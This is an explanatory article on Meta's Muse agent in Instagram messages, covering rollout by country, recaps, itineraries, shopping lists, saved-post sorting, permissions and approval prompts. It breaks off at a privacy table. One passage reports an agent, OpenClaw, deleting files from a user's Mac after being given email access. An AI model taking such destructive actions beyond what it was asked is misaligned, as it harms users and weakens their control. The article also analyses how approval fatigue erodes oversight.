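# Meta's Muse AI agent in Instagram direct messages

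## What Muse is and what Meta added to Instagram

Muse is the personal AI agent of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A personal agent answers questions and also carries out tasks for one person through apps and websites. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and began adding it to Instagram on 24 November 2026, so that people could message the agent from the same inbox they use to message their friends.

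Muse appears as a chat thread among a user's direct messages (DMs), Instagram's private messages. Users can forward a post to Muse and ask about it, ask for a recap of what they have missed, or have Muse turn their saved posts and reels (short videos) into a travel itinerary or a shopping list.

### The launch of 24 November

Meta announced the feature on Threads, its text-based social network. According to *Meta comienza a integrar su agente de IA Muse en los mensajes* (2026), by the Spanish news agency Europa Press, Meta presented the Instagram chat in the post as a way to turn saved content into "real plans" without leaving Instagram. *Meta Brings Muse Into Instagram DMs* (Faisal, 2026), an article for the technology news site Paktechstan, reports that the feature works on iOS and Android and that Meta started in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore.

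Europa Press gives the same five but credits them to the American news site TechCrunch, not to Meta's post. Both lists may come from one article, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

On the same day, Instagram also began showing people in the United States and Canada a prompt when they save a post, offering to have Muse organise it. If they accept, Muse can sort their saved posts into Collections, Instagram's named folders for bookmarks. *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* (Bell, 2026), on the technology site Engadget, features this prompt in its one-line summary. That emphasis seems reasonable, because people have to open the chat themselves, while the prompt appears to anyone saving a post, including people who may never have heard of Muse.

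TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs* describes the difference between countries more broadly, saying that only users in the United States and Canada get the full range of features. Faisal names only one difference, the save prompt, so users in Mexico or Japan probably get much the same chat.

Faisal reports that Meta was adding the chat gradually within the five countries and that some users might wait a few days before Muse appeared in their inbox. An Instagram user in Toronto who did not see it on 25 November might therefore have received it later.

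People must also connect their Instagram account to a Muse account before the chat will work, according to Faisal. Europa Press does not mention this requirement, but both report that every conversation with Muse on Instagram also appears in the separate Muse app, as what Faisal calls a side chat, and that the user can continue it in either place. Meta could hardly do that without knowing which Muse account belongs to which Instagram user. The Instagram chat is therefore another way to use an agent that the person already has or has to set up.

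Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse is for people aged 18 and over in the United Kingdom. Neither Faisal nor Europa Press gives a separate age limit for the Instagram chat. If Meta applies the same limit to Muse accounts in the five launch countries, Instagram users under 18 would be unable to use the chat, because it requires a linked account. This is an inference, as Meta has not stated such a rule for Instagram.

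Less of this was new than the announcement might suggest. *Introducing Muse*, Meta's September launch text for the agent, includes an example in which Muse turns a recipe reel saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Meta was therefore already advertising the use of saved Instagram posts before it added Muse to the Instagram inbox. Instagram was also not the first messaging app to include Muse. The September text lists WhatsApp as an option, although Europa Press writes that people previously had to go to Muse's own app or website. In November, Meta made it quicker to share a post with Muse. Users can now send one to Muse as soon as they come across it, and in two countries Instagram suggests doing so.

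### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Suppose somebody wants a weekend in Montreal for two, and types the same request into a chatbot and into an agent.

A chatbot returns text, even when a lot of work goes into its answer. My Startup World's *Meta unveils Muse Spark to power smarter, faster Meta AI* describes an example that Meta gave for its own chatbot, Meta AI, in which a family is planning a trip to Florida. The system divides the job among several "sub-agents". One drafts an itinerary, another compares Orlando with the Florida Keys, and a third looks for things that children would enjoy. The system then combines the results into a single answer, but someone still has to book the hotel. "Agent" has a narrower meaning here than in "personal agent", because these sub-agents are parts of a program that all contribute to one reply.

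An agent can also act on the request. Meta writes in *Introducing Muse* that Muse can open a browser and fill out forms. For the weekend in Montreal, it would look through hotel and train websites, enter the dates and the travellers' details, and get as far as the payment page. Muse should stop there, because Meta says it checks with the user before a purchase.

Muse can also keep working after the user closes the app, because each person's Muse runs on a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in Meta's data centres. It comes back to the user when something changes, such as a room opening up at a full hotel, or when it needs approval. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* adds that this computer has a file system and a terminal (a window for typing commands) as well as the browser. Muse can use these to make documents, web pages and small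 tools, such as a spending tracker or a shared budget for a trip.

Muse also stores details from earlier conversations and can use them later without a reminder. In Meta's example of a dinner party, Muse considers the dietary restrictions of the user's friends before it sends the invitations. Similarly, if the user had once mentioned that their partner was a vegetarian, Muse could use that detail when choosing restaurants for the Montreal plan.

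These are Meta's descriptions of what it designed Muse to do, and they don't show how often it succeeds. Some of the listed abilities are not unique to agents, since many chatbots search the web and some keep notes about their users. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots, with an interface that resembles a text thread and so looks much like a chatbot's.

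A more useful way to tell an agent from a chatbot is to look at what has changed by the time the program finishes. A chatbot only gives the user text to read, while an agent may have made a reservation in the user's name, sent an email or charged a card. Their mistakes therefore have different consequences. A user has a chance to notice that a chatbot got the dates of the weekend wrong before booking anything, but if an agent gets them wrong and the user approves the purchase without reading closely, the user has paid for the wrong weekend.

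By this test, the Instagram chat does both chatbot and agent work. Explaining a post or recapping what someone has missed is chatbot work, which Meta could have offered without an agent. Sorting bookmarks into Collections is modest agent work, since it changes something in the user's account. Booking and paying are fully agent work, but Europa Press and Faisal describe travel bookings and purchases as things Muse does in general. For the Instagram chat in particular, they list itineraries, grocery lists, shopping comparisons and folders. A user who wants the Montreal hotel booked could presumably continue the conversation in the Muse app and ask for it there.

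### Muse, Muse Spark and Meta AI

Meta's product names are easy to mix up, and searches for one product often return articles about another.

The Muse agent runs on Muse Spark, a family of large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply). Most people will never use Muse Spark directly, but software developers can pay Meta for direct access to it.

Meta AI, a general chatbot, had been in Instagram's messages for more than two years when Muse arrived there. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says Meta released it in April 2024, in English and only in some countries. Meta built it into the search and messaging functions of Facebook, WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, with a blue ring as its logo. PhoneArena's *Meta AI is in your Instagram DMs* reports a later expansion to 22 countries, including Mexico, and to seven more languages.

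eSafety notes that Meta included Meta AI automatically in the countries where it was available, so people found it in their search bar whether they wanted it or not. But Muse requires the user to connect an account first. The save prompt also appears without anyone asking for it, though the user still has to agree before Muse does anything with the post.

The Muse agent and the Meta AI chatbot share a family of models. In 2024 Meta AI still ran on Llama 3, one of a series of models that Meta released openly for others to use. The press report *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* describes the new family as a clean break from Llama, and as proprietary, meaning that Meta keeps the model to itself. Meta then put Muse Spark into Meta AI as well; the Florida example above comes from that upgrade. The agent differs from the chatbot in what Meta has built around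 the model: a computer on which it can act, a store of what the user has told it, and permission to use the user's other accounts. iPhone in Canada (2026), a news site for Apple users, reported on the day of the American launch that Muse was a different product from the Meta AI app its readers could already download.

Meta also uses the name Muse for other products. On its developer website, it lists Muse Image, Muse Glimmer and Muse Voice Transcribe beside Muse Spark, along with a developer product, Muse Code. Muse Image is the one most likely to confuse an Instagram user, because it is in Instagram too. It generates pictures, and Meta made it available in the United States through Instagram, WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, according to Engadget's *Meta's new Muse Image model accepts Instagram accounts as a prompt*.

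Complaints about "Muse" can refer to Meta's image tools rather than the agent. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported outrage among Instagram users because Meta had let people use these tools to apply AI effects to photos from other users' public accounts without asking the owners. The agent was released two months later, so this dispute is not evidence of how it handles personal data.

### From the first model to the Instagram inbox

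Meta went from the first Muse model to the Instagram chat in about seven months. Muse Spark appeared in April 2026, and version 1.1 was in public preview by July. Version 1.3 followed on 2 September. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said this version would help prepare the way for personal agents. Meta announced Muse six days later.

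The agent was at first available only in the United States. Canada's App Store did not list it on launch day, but ten days later Blake (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* that it had arrived. Singapore followed in October, according to Faisal. Mexico became the first country in Latin America to get it in early November, according to the Mexican newspaper Tribuna in *Meta lanza en México a Muse, su nuevo agente de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Muse then launched in Australia in the week before 24 November and in the United Kingdom on 24 November. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K*, describes these two launches as part of a push to make Muse Meta's next big platform.

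| Country | Muse itself | Muse chat in Instagram (first group, 24 November) | Prompt on saving a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 September | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | 18 September | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | October | Yes | No |
| Mexico | Early November | Yes | No |
| Japan | By 24 November | Yes | No |
| Australia | Week before 24 November | No | No |
| United Kingdom | 24 November | No | No |

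On 24 November, Meta launched Muse in Britain and announced the Instagram chat, but the chat was not yet available to users in Britain or Australia. British users could use Muse in its own app, on the web and in WhatsApp, under terms and conditions on which Meta had worked with the Competition and Markets Authority, the British regulator for competition and consumer protection. Faisal wrote on 25 November that Meta had given no date for further markets and had not announced the Instagram chat for the United Kingdom, India or the rest of Europe.

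## How Muse turns Instagram activity into plans and summaries

The simplest way to use Muse in Instagram chat is to send it a post and ask about it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, introduced the feature by telling users they could now message Muse for more context on a post, place or product they were looking at, according to *Meta leva IA Muse ao Instagram para automatizar tarefas*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper Estadão. Other functions are much more demanding, and at least one may need information that the user never sends to Muse.

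### Explaining a post and recapping what the user missed

Suppose someone receives a meme they don't understand, such as a photo of a goalkeeper lying face down on the grass with the caption "Monday". They forward it to Muse and ask why people find it funny. Muse has to identify what is happening in the picture and connect it to something outside the post, perhaps a match from the night before. It then replies in the chat with a short explanation.

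Muse Spark, the model behind Muse, can probably interpret the picture. iPhone in Canada's *Meta Launches Muse Spark AI* (2026) reported in April that the model can interpret photos as well as text, so a user can photograph a shelf of snacks and ask which ones are high in protein. But the joke depends on the match, and a model that finished training months earlier would have no information about it, so Muse would have to search the web.

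Reels are harder to interpret than photos because the important detail might be in the speech, the caption or text that stays on screen for two seconds. Meta does not explain in its September launch text how Muse processes a video or whether it uses the sound. This omission also matters for the trips and recipes below, because many of them begin with a reel.

The recap is the vaguest function. Faisal writes that users can ask Muse to catch them up on what they have missed, but doesn't say where they missed it. TechRadar's *Meta slides Muse AI into Instagram direct messages* mentions both catching up on memes and summarising the user's "latest conversations". Muse could explain the week's memes using public posts, but to summarise a group chat it would need messages that other people wrote to each other. "Latest conversations" could also mean the user's earlier chats with Muse itself. Estadão's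 fairly long list of functions doesn't include a recap of messages.

If Muse does recap group chats, the user supplies almost nothing beyond the question. For example, six friends might exchange 140 messages about a birthday dinner while one of them is on a flight. When she lands and asks what she missed, Muse has to find the relevant chat and tell her in a few sentences that the dinner has moved from Friday to Saturday and that someone asked her to bring the cake, leaving out the other 130-odd messages. If the recap omitted the cake request, she would have no way of knowing without reading the whole conversation.

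### Trips, products and outfits

To plan a trip, the user sends Muse a travel post or points to one. Estadão reports that Muse can then look up attractions and places to stay in the area, give fares and prices, and suggest activities. Faisal describes the result as an itinerary built around a saved reel.

Muse first has to work out where the reel was filmed, which is easy if the creator tagged the location but hard if the caption doesn't name the place either. It then needs facts that travel reels rarely include, such as opening days, seasonal closures and the distance from the hotel.

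Adding a stop to an existing plan takes some of the same work. If a user has already planned three days in Lisbon and sends Muse a reel about a museum, Muse has to find a day when the museum is open and a gap long enough to visit it, preferably between stops that are nearby. It might have to move another stop to make room. If it only added the museum to the end of Monday's list, the museum might be closed by then or the user might not have time to get there.

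Shopping begins with a post that shows a product. Faisal says Muse can compare prices and options, and Estadão says it can find the best offers on products in posts. Identifying the product is usually the difficult part. A reel might show a green waxed jacket without naming the brand, and there are hundreds like it. A similar jacket at half the price could be a good suggestion, but it isn't a deal on the one in the reel, so Muse should make clear whether it has found the same product or a substitute. The lowest price also may not be the best offer, which depends on delivery costs, available sizes and how far the user trusts the seller.

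Mistakes matter less with outfit ideas, because a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. Estadão reports that Muse can suggest looks from videos the user shares with it. A video shows which style interests the user, but not what clothes they already own, what they can spend or whether they are dressing for an office. The user can add those details in a sentence, but Muse can still suggest outfits without them.

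### Sorting saved posts into Collections

Instagram users had been sorting their own saved posts for nine years before Muse offered to do it. MacRumors (2017) reported that Instagram launched Collections in April 2017, four months after it first let people save posts. Instagram said 46 percent of its users had saved at least one post by then. Users could choose a folder or create a new one when saving a post, but many presumably never used folders.

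The user only has to ask Muse or accept the prompt that appears when they save a post. Muse then looks through the saved posts, identifies their common themes and creates folders for them. The folders appear in the user's Instagram account, where the user can browse them without opening the chat.

Saved posts can often be sorted in more than one reasonable way. A reel of a cook making okonomiyaki in Osaka could go under "Recipes" or "Japan", depending on whether the user wants to make the pancake or visit the restaurant. Muse also has to decide how many folders to create. Someone with 400 saved posts would get little use from either three large folders or 90 small ones. Estadão reports that users can ask Muse to undo its actions, which makes a poor arrangement less of a nuisance.

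Estadão also reports that at first only users in the United States and Canada could use this sorting or turn posts into shopping lists, itineraries and outfit ideas. This restriction is wider than the one Faisal gives, and it fits TechRadar's description somewhat better. If Estadão is right, users in Mexico, Japan and Singapore could at first ask the chat about posts but not do much with them.

### What "based on your activity" means

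TechRadar writes in its headline that Muse's help with memes, travel and meals will "all be based on your activity". The phrase could mean that Muse uses one forwarded reel or years of viewing habits.

Here, a result counts as based on a user's activity if Muse used a record of something the user did on Instagram, beyond the words of the request. Suppose two people both type "plan five dinners for four" and get different plans. The plans are based on their activity if they differ because the two people have saved different recipes, but not if they differ only because one person also typed "no fish".

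| Activity data | Example | Does Meta state that Muse uses it? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the user hands over | Forwarding a reel to the Muse chat | Yes |
| Posts the user has already saved | A year of bookmarked recipes | Yes |
| Messages in other chats | A group's discussion of a birthday dinner | Not clearly; the press describes recaps |
| Interests inferred from viewing | Watching running videos to the end without saving any | No such statement at launch |

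The evidence for the first two rows is good. Mosseri's statement covers posts that users ask about, and in Meta's September example, Muse turns a saved recipe reel into a grocery list. Muse would also need access to users' bookmarks to sort them.

The evidence on whether Muse reads messages in other chats comes from TechRadar's and Faisal's descriptions of the recap, and neither quotes Meta on which messages Muse can read. A real summary of a user's group chats would require those messages, including what the other members wrote, and those members' privacy is a separate problem. But it is too early to conclude from an ambiguous phrase that Muse reads the whole inbox.

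TechRadar says Muse can create meal plans, itineraries and outfits "based on your algorithm". Instagram users often say "my algorithm" to mean the system that recommends posts to them and what it has inferred about their tastes. If TechRadar means the phrase in this sense, Muse can use those inferences when it makes plans for a user.

Meta's launch statements don't support that. Mosseri refers to something the user is looking at and chooses to ask about. In its September text about Muse in general, Meta mentions learning from conversations, but not viewing history or the recommendation system. Social Media Today, a trade publication, comes closer, reporting that Muse will connect to people's Facebook and Instagram profiles "for expanded context". "Profiles" could mean just names, biographies and users' own posts, or much more.

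Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, which explains how Instagram chooses posts to show people, lists ways users can influence the system, including hiding a post to help limit similar content and saving a recommended post to a collection. A save can therefore affect what Instagram recommends, but that doesn't mean Instagram passes its estimate of the user's tastes to Muse.

TechRadar's phrase may just refer loosely to saved posts. The plans it mentions don't require anything more, since Muse can make a meal plan from recipes the user has saved and suggest outfits from videos the user has shared. Even if Muse never uses viewing history, the recommendation system would still influence these plans indirectly, because it helped decide which recipes and videos the user saw.

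Muse may use viewing data even though Meta's launch announcement doesn't mention it, because a launch announcement doesn't list everything a product uses. A user could get some evidence by asking Muse for suggestions without sharing or saving anything relevant. For example, if someone watches a lot of running videos but has never mentioned running to Muse or in any account it can read, an unprompted recommendation for running shoes might suggest that Muse uses viewing data. One such recommendation could easily be a coincidence, so several would be needed for stronger evidence.

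### Five recipe reels, five dinners

Of Muse's functions, Meta describes the grocery list most clearly. Making a list from a single reel, as in Meta's example, looks easy, but TechRadar mentions meals for the week. A weekly plan requires Muse to read several recipes correctly and combine them.

In this invented example, a household of four has saved five recipe reels and asks Muse to turn them into five dinners and one shopping list. To keep the arithmetic short, the table covers only onions and tins of tomatoes.

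| Saved reel | People it serves | Multiply by | Onions: in reel → needed | Tins of tomatoes: in reel → needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickpea curry | 2 | 2 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
| Tomato pasta | 4 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Roast chicken thighs | 6 | 2/3 | 3 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Peanut noodles | 2 | 2 | 1 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Lentil soup | Not stated | 1, if it serves 4 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Total | | | 8 → 9 | 4 → 5 |

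Muse has to extract the ingredients, the amounts and the number of servings from each reel. It then divides the number of people eating by the number the recipe serves, and multiplies every amount by the result. For this household of four, it doubles the amounts in the curry recipe, which serves two, and uses two thirds of the amounts in the chicken recipe, which serves six.

An agent that skipped this step and added up the amounts the cooks used would list eight onions and four tins of tomatoes. The household needs nine onions and five tins if the soup serves four, or eleven and six if it serves two. The soup reel doesn't include the number of servings, and the shopping list wouldn't show that both totals depend on it.

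Scaling a recipe can also produce fractions of ingredients that are sold whole. Two thirds of a two-egg recipe needs one and a third eggs, so Muse has to round up or suggest a small change to the recipe. Cooking times don't scale in proportion to quantities, so twice as much curry doesn't take twice as long, though it may need a bigger pan.

Next, Muse has to merge the five lists. It should combine "One onion", "1 medium brown onion" and "half an onion, diced, plus the other half for the garnish" into one line, but list spring onions separately. If the curry reel uses the word "coriander" and the noodle reel uses "cilantro", the household may need one bunch of leaves or two. It may also need a jar of seeds, because British cooks call both the leaves and the seeds "coriander". One cook might measure tomatoes in tins and another in cups. Muse also can't account for onions already in the kitchen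 unless someone tells it about them.

A short cooking video can leave out amounts. Cooks often pour in oil without measuring it or say "a good handful of lentils", and viewers who cook regularly can judge how much to use. Muse could look for a written version of the recipe, estimate the amount from similar dishes, or ask the user. An estimate is fine for oil if Muse labels it as an estimate.

Allergens are a more serious omission. The peanut noodles are easy to recognise, but if the cook adds a spoonful of curry paste to the curry, the reel may not show the jar, and some curry pastes contain shrimp. If the user once told Muse that their daughter is allergic to shellfish, remembering this only helps if Muse also infers that the paste might contain shellfish and warns the user about an ingredient that appears nowhere in the reel.

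It doesn't take many mistakes to spoil a weekly plan. Suppose Muse reads each recipe correctly 95% of the time, and that a mistake in one recipe doesn't make a mistake in another more or less likely. The 95% is only an illustration, since the accuracy of Muse on real recipes is a matter for testing. The chance that all five are right is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

or about 77%. A household that used Muse this way every week would get at least one misread recipe in about twelve weeks of the year. Merging the lists is another chance to go wrong. If Muse also did that correctly 95% of the time, the figure for the whole plan would fall to about 74%. To get all five recipes right in 95% of weeks, Muse would have to read each one correctly about 99% of the time.

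Muse's mistakes probably aren't quite independent. If all five reels come from a cook who never states quantities, Muse may get several wrong that week, and it may get none wrong in a week when the user saves reels from a more careful cook. With the same 95% accuracy per recipe, the chance of reading all five correctly could range from 75%, if no two mistakes ever fell in the same week, to 95%, if mistakes always came together. The 77% calculated by assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case, and the true figure could be considerably better.

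The calculation also gives every mistake the same weight. An extra onion does little harm, and a user who reads "12 cloves of garlic" for a two-person pasta will probably check the reel. A missing allergen is more dangerous and harder to spot, because nothing on the list looks odd. Muse could reduce the risk by showing which reel each ingredient came from and which amounts it had guessed. The user could then check three doubtful lines instead of watching all five videos again.

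### Saves as evidence of intent

So far the household has told Muse that it wants to cook these five recipes. Choosing recipes from everything the user has saved is much harder for Muse, because people save posts for many reasons.

Instagram records the same action whatever the reason for saving a post. Someone might save a reel of a €900 tasting menu they would love to try but know they never will, or a video of a man deep-frying a watermelon because it is funny. A vegetarian might save a steak recipe for her father's birthday.

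Saving a recipe may be weak evidence that a user plans to cook it. Suppose a user sees 100 recipe reels and seriously intends to cook two of them. She saves 90% of the recipes she intends to cook and 10% of the others for other reasons. On average, she saves 1.8 recipes she intends to cook and 9.8 she doesn't, so she intends to cook only about 16% of the recipes she saves.

The chance that she meant to cook a given recipe rose from 2% to about 16% once she saved it. But if Muse treated every saved recipe as a plan, it would still be wrong about five times out of six. The more selectively someone saves posts, the better evidence their saves would be.

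A collection's name can suggest why the user saved a post. A reel in a folder called "Lisbon in May" is probably part of a plan, while one in a folder called "lol" probably isn't. But the user may not have chosen the post. Social Media Today describes "collaborative collections", which let everyone in a chat add posts to a shared folder. If a friend adds a skydiving centre to the Lisbon folder, Muse shouldn't assume that the user wants to go skydiving. Collections that Muse created itself are weaker evidence still, because their names reflect Muse's interpretation of the posts rather than the user's reasons for saving them.

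Saved posts also go out of date. A user may have bookmarked a restaurant before a trip in 2023 and never removed it, since unused bookmarks do no harm. An agent that makes plans from saved posts needs to distinguish trips the user hopes to take from those they have already taken.

The vegetarian's steak recipe is especially awkward because it seems to conflict with Muse's information that she doesn't eat meat. Muse may correctly leave the recipe out of her weekly plan, but it would be wrong to leave the steak out when she asks for help with her father's birthday. Or it may infer from the save that she has started eating meat, and suggest a steakhouse the next time she travels. Meta says users can tell Muse to forget specific things it has learned, but she would first have to discover that Muse had made this inference.

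Her save might also lead Instagram to show her more steak recipes. She could then save another for the same birthday, and Muse would have two saves suggesting an interest she doesn't have.

When someone saves a post and the prompt appears, they still know why they saved it, so it is a good moment to ask. Accepting the offer to organise the post doesn't reveal the reason, though. Muse can reasonably guess when sorting posts, since a steak recipe in the wrong folder does no harm. For a shopping list, it would do better to ask which saved recipes the user wants to cook this week and for how many people.

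## What Muse may do without asking

Meta requires Muse to ask permission before some actions but not others. Reports on the Instagram chat disagree about which actions require it, and the requirement also depends on what the user has already allowed. These requests are separate from the questions Muse asks to clarify a task, such as which saved recipes a household wants to cook.

### Connecting, limiting and disconnecting services

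A user first chooses which services to connect. Instagram is one of them, since the chat needs a linked account. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, also lists email, calendars, and smart-home, financial and health apps. Someone planning a trip to Lisbon might connect their email so Muse can find the hotel confirmation, but not their bank.

The user then decides how much access to give. In Meta's example, a person can let Muse read their email, or let it send email too. With read-only access, Muse could find the check-in time and draft a note to the hotel about a late arrival, but the user would have to send it. Read-only access protects the user better than a request to approve each email, because nobody can send one by tapping "yes" too quickly.

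It is less clear whether Instagram users can let Muse read their saved posts but not their private messages. Neither Meta's launch text nor Faisal's article describes separate settings for the two.

Axios reports that users can also limit permission for a service to a particular task, transaction or period of time. The Lisbon traveller could let Muse edit their calendar until the trip is over. Limits by task matter most for jobs with many small steps. Meta says Muse can negotiate for people and help them sell a car for more, but a seller who had to approve every message to every buyer would be doing most of the negotiating. The seller might prefer to let Muse discuss only that car with buyers, and have it ask again before accepting an offer.

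A separate program called Sentinel checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet, and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action, so Muse can do much of its work without asking the user each time.

Meta promises users a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do, and Axios adds that they can see the browser in which Muse works. The planned actions are probably the more useful part of the record, because users can still stop them.

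A user can reduce Muse's access or disconnect a service at any time. This prevents further actions through that service but doesn't undo what Muse has already done, such as sending an email or buying a pair of shoes.

### What the reports disagree about

Europa Press writes that Muse will take no action without the user's prior approval. Faisal attributes a narrower promise to Meta, that Muse will not publish, send or make anything public without approval. Only the first rule would require Muse to ask before renaming a folder.

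Meta's wording supports the narrower version. In September it wrote that Muse checks with people "before sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase". The word "sensitive" would be unnecessary if Muse asked before every action. Axios also reports that Meta designed Muse to proceed with lower-risk tasks once the user has authorised them. Both statements are about Muse in general, and Meta could have set a stricter rule for Instagram eleven weeks later. But Faisal's version, which is about the Instagram launch, is also narrow.

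Europa Press may have meant only that Muse won't rearrange saved posts uninvited, since its sentence comes right after a description of Muse sorting them into folders. That would fit the save prompt, which the user has to accept. The original instruction could also count as approval. Someone who types "sort my saved posts" would then have approved all the sorting that follows, and the two reports would hardly disagree.

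Faisal's list leaves out purchases, so it can't be complete for Muse as a whole. Meta includes them, and so did the App Store listing that Android Authority described before the launch, which had screenshots of users approving a message or a payment. Together, these sources cover publishing, sending and spending.

None of them mentions deleting, which is surprising because Axios illustrates the risks of agents with a deletion. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, had given a different agent, OpenClaw, access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac. Meta may well treat deletion as sensitive, since it gives its two sensitive actions only as examples. Asking Muse to undo a deletion may not help, since an agent can't always recover a deleted file.

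### A café, a friend and a pair of shoes

The table lists three tasks that could begin with an Instagram post and for which the different versions matter. It shows whether Muse has to ask first, according to each source.

| Action | Europa Press, on Instagram | Faisal, on Instagram | Meta, on Muse in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a café to a private itinerary | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Send the itinerary to a friend | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least by email |
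| Buy shoes found in a post | Yes | Purchases not mentioned | Yes |

If the Lisbon traveller forwards a post about a café and writes "add this to Saturday", asking for permission again would only be a nuisance. Muse could conceivably also add the café unprompted because the traveller had saved the post, since Meta advertises it as an agent that acts on its own initiative. The traveller wouldn't have requested that change, but nobody else sees the itinerary and the traveller can remove the café in a few seconds.

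The same edit can have larger consequences. If the traveller has shared the itinerary with the group, four people may turn up at the café. If Saturday is already full, Muse might cancel a lunch reservation to make room. The user would probably see this as part of "add this to Saturday" unless the restaurant charged a cancellation fee. It would be sensible for Muse to treat the cancellation as a separate action and ask first, but Meta's two examples don't show whether it does.

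All the sources agree that Muse should ask before sending the itinerary to a friend. It is less clear whether Muse can send it from Instagram. Faisal's promise about sending suggests that it might, but neither he nor Europa Press describes Muse messaging another Instagram user. The traveller may have to forward the plan themselves or have Muse email it.

If Muse does send the itinerary, the timing of the confirmation request matters. The traveller gave the instruction "Send this to Ana" before seeing the message, and may know two Anas. The itinerary might also contain the hotel's booking reference, which, together with a surname, is sometimes enough to change or cancel a reservation. The traveller can catch both problems if the confirmation request appears when the message is ready and shows the recipient and full text, but not if it only reads "Send itinerary to Ana?"

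Under Meta's general rule, Muse also needs approval to buy the shoes. It can pay through Link, a payment service from Stripe. Before paying, Muse has to find the shoes, choose a seller and a size, and perhaps open an account with the shop and enter a home address. A shop the user has never heard of may therefore have their name and address before Muse asks for approval. Meta's text doesn't make clear whether filling in a form with these details counts as sensitive.

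The case is harder if the user writes, "Buy them if they drop below €80 before Friday." This is the kind of narrow permission that Axios describes, limited to one transaction and a few days. Suppose the price falls to €78 on Wednesday night and one pair is left. The shoes may be gone by morning if Muse asks first, but buying them without checking at the time seems to break Meta's rule, even though the user clearly asked for the purchase. Meta could reasonably choose either, and its September text doesn't settle which it chose.

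### Does approval keep the user in control?

Approval requests are meant to let Muse do much of the work while the user decides whether anything important happens, much as a manager might sign letters that an assistant has prepared. This works only if a request appears before every important action, the request describes the action accurately, and the user reads it.

Whether Muse asks first depends on which kinds of action Meta considers sensitive, and Meta can't know everything that would make an action important to a particular person. Adding a dinner to a calendar is trivial for most people, but it could spoil a surprise party for a partner who can see the calendar.

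An accurate description can also leave out what the user most needs to know. Suppose Muse finds a pair of shoes that looks like the one in the post but is a cheaper model. Its approval request gives the correct name, size, price and seller of the cheaper pair. The user, thinking of the pair in the post, approves the request and buys the wrong shoes. Showing the original post beside the product would help more than a longer description.

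Other companies' rules can also matter. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A user could approve a booking, get exactly the table they approved, and still lose their Resy account. Their approval allows Muse to act for them, but it doesn't oblige Resy to accept the booking. A good approval request would include a warning about this risk.

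The last condition, that the user reads the request, is the most doubtful. People who see the same kind of prompt many times a day, and almost always want to approve it, learn to do so without reading. The requests then give a false sense of safety, because there is a record of the user agreeing to something they never considered. Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios that asking about every small action can lead people to approve requests by reflex, which can undermine safety.

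Muse requires approval for more sensitive actions but can proceed with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised, so it asks less often. A hypothetical example shows why this could work. Suppose Muse takes 200 actions in a month, ten of which the user would refuse after a proper look, but the user has the patience to read only 20 requests and approves the rest unread. If Muse asked about every action, the user would approve 180 of them without reading the requests.

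If Muse asks about all 200 actions, and the 20 that the user reads are effectively random, the user will catch one of the ten mistakes on average:

10 × 20/200 = 1

Now suppose Muse asks only about the 20 actions it rates as riskiest, and six of the ten mistakes are among them. The user reads all 20 requests and catches all six. Four mistakes go through without a request, which is much better than nine. Under these assumptions, asking about only 20 actions is an improvement as long as Muse chooses them better than at random.

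So Meta's reply is a good one for most people, but it has a drawback that mostly affects careful users. Someone who would have read all 200 requests could have caught all ten mistakes, but now cannot stop four of them in advance. They can look for those four in the record of actions, but by then Muse may already have acted. The record is also long, and a user who is tired of reading requests is unlikely to read it instead.

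Meta's reply also drops the argument's first condition, that Muse asks before every action that matters. Muse now asks before actions that Meta considers sensitive, but for many others it relies on permission the user gave earlier, when they knew less. For example, a user might let Muse add events to her calendar in March, when only she can see it. In June she shares the calendar with her colleagues, and in July Muse adds a job interview with a competitor. She authorised this kind of action, and adding an event is normally low-risk, so Muse has no obvious reason to ask. A permission that expired after a month would have prevented the problem, but she would have had to answer one more request every month.

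OpenAI makes a similar compromise in ChatGPT and leaves part of the choice to the user. Before ChatGPT acts in a connected app, OpenAI says, the user may be able to refuse, allow the action once, or approve it along with future low-risk actions on the same account. Some personal accounts also have an option to always allow supported actions, though not every option appears every time.

These choices let cautious people keep approving actions one at a time and let impatient people stop the prompts. But the broader options appear when the user wants to get on with something else. Someone who chooses "Allow low-risk actions" to add one event to their calendar has also decided how next month's events will be handled, probably with no more thought than they gave this one. Muse users who set a standing permission mid-task could easily make the same mistake. It would be safer to let them approve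 the one action immediately and offer the standing permission later, with a few examples of what Muse would have done under it.

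## Who can see the messages and other data

Refusing an approval request can stop Muse from sending a message, but it doesn't affect what Muse has already read. By then, the messages it read, such as a hotel confirmation or an argument between friends, may be on a computer in Meta's cloud. Meta has made privacy central to its case for Muse. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) describes this emphasis as a major shift for a company that depends so heavily on customer data.

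A "private" conversation might be closed to other users but open to Meta's staff, or hidden from advertisers but used to train a model. Meta's answers about privacy cover Muse in general, mostly date from September, and rely on different kinds of protection.

| Who or what might reach the data | Meta's answer | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
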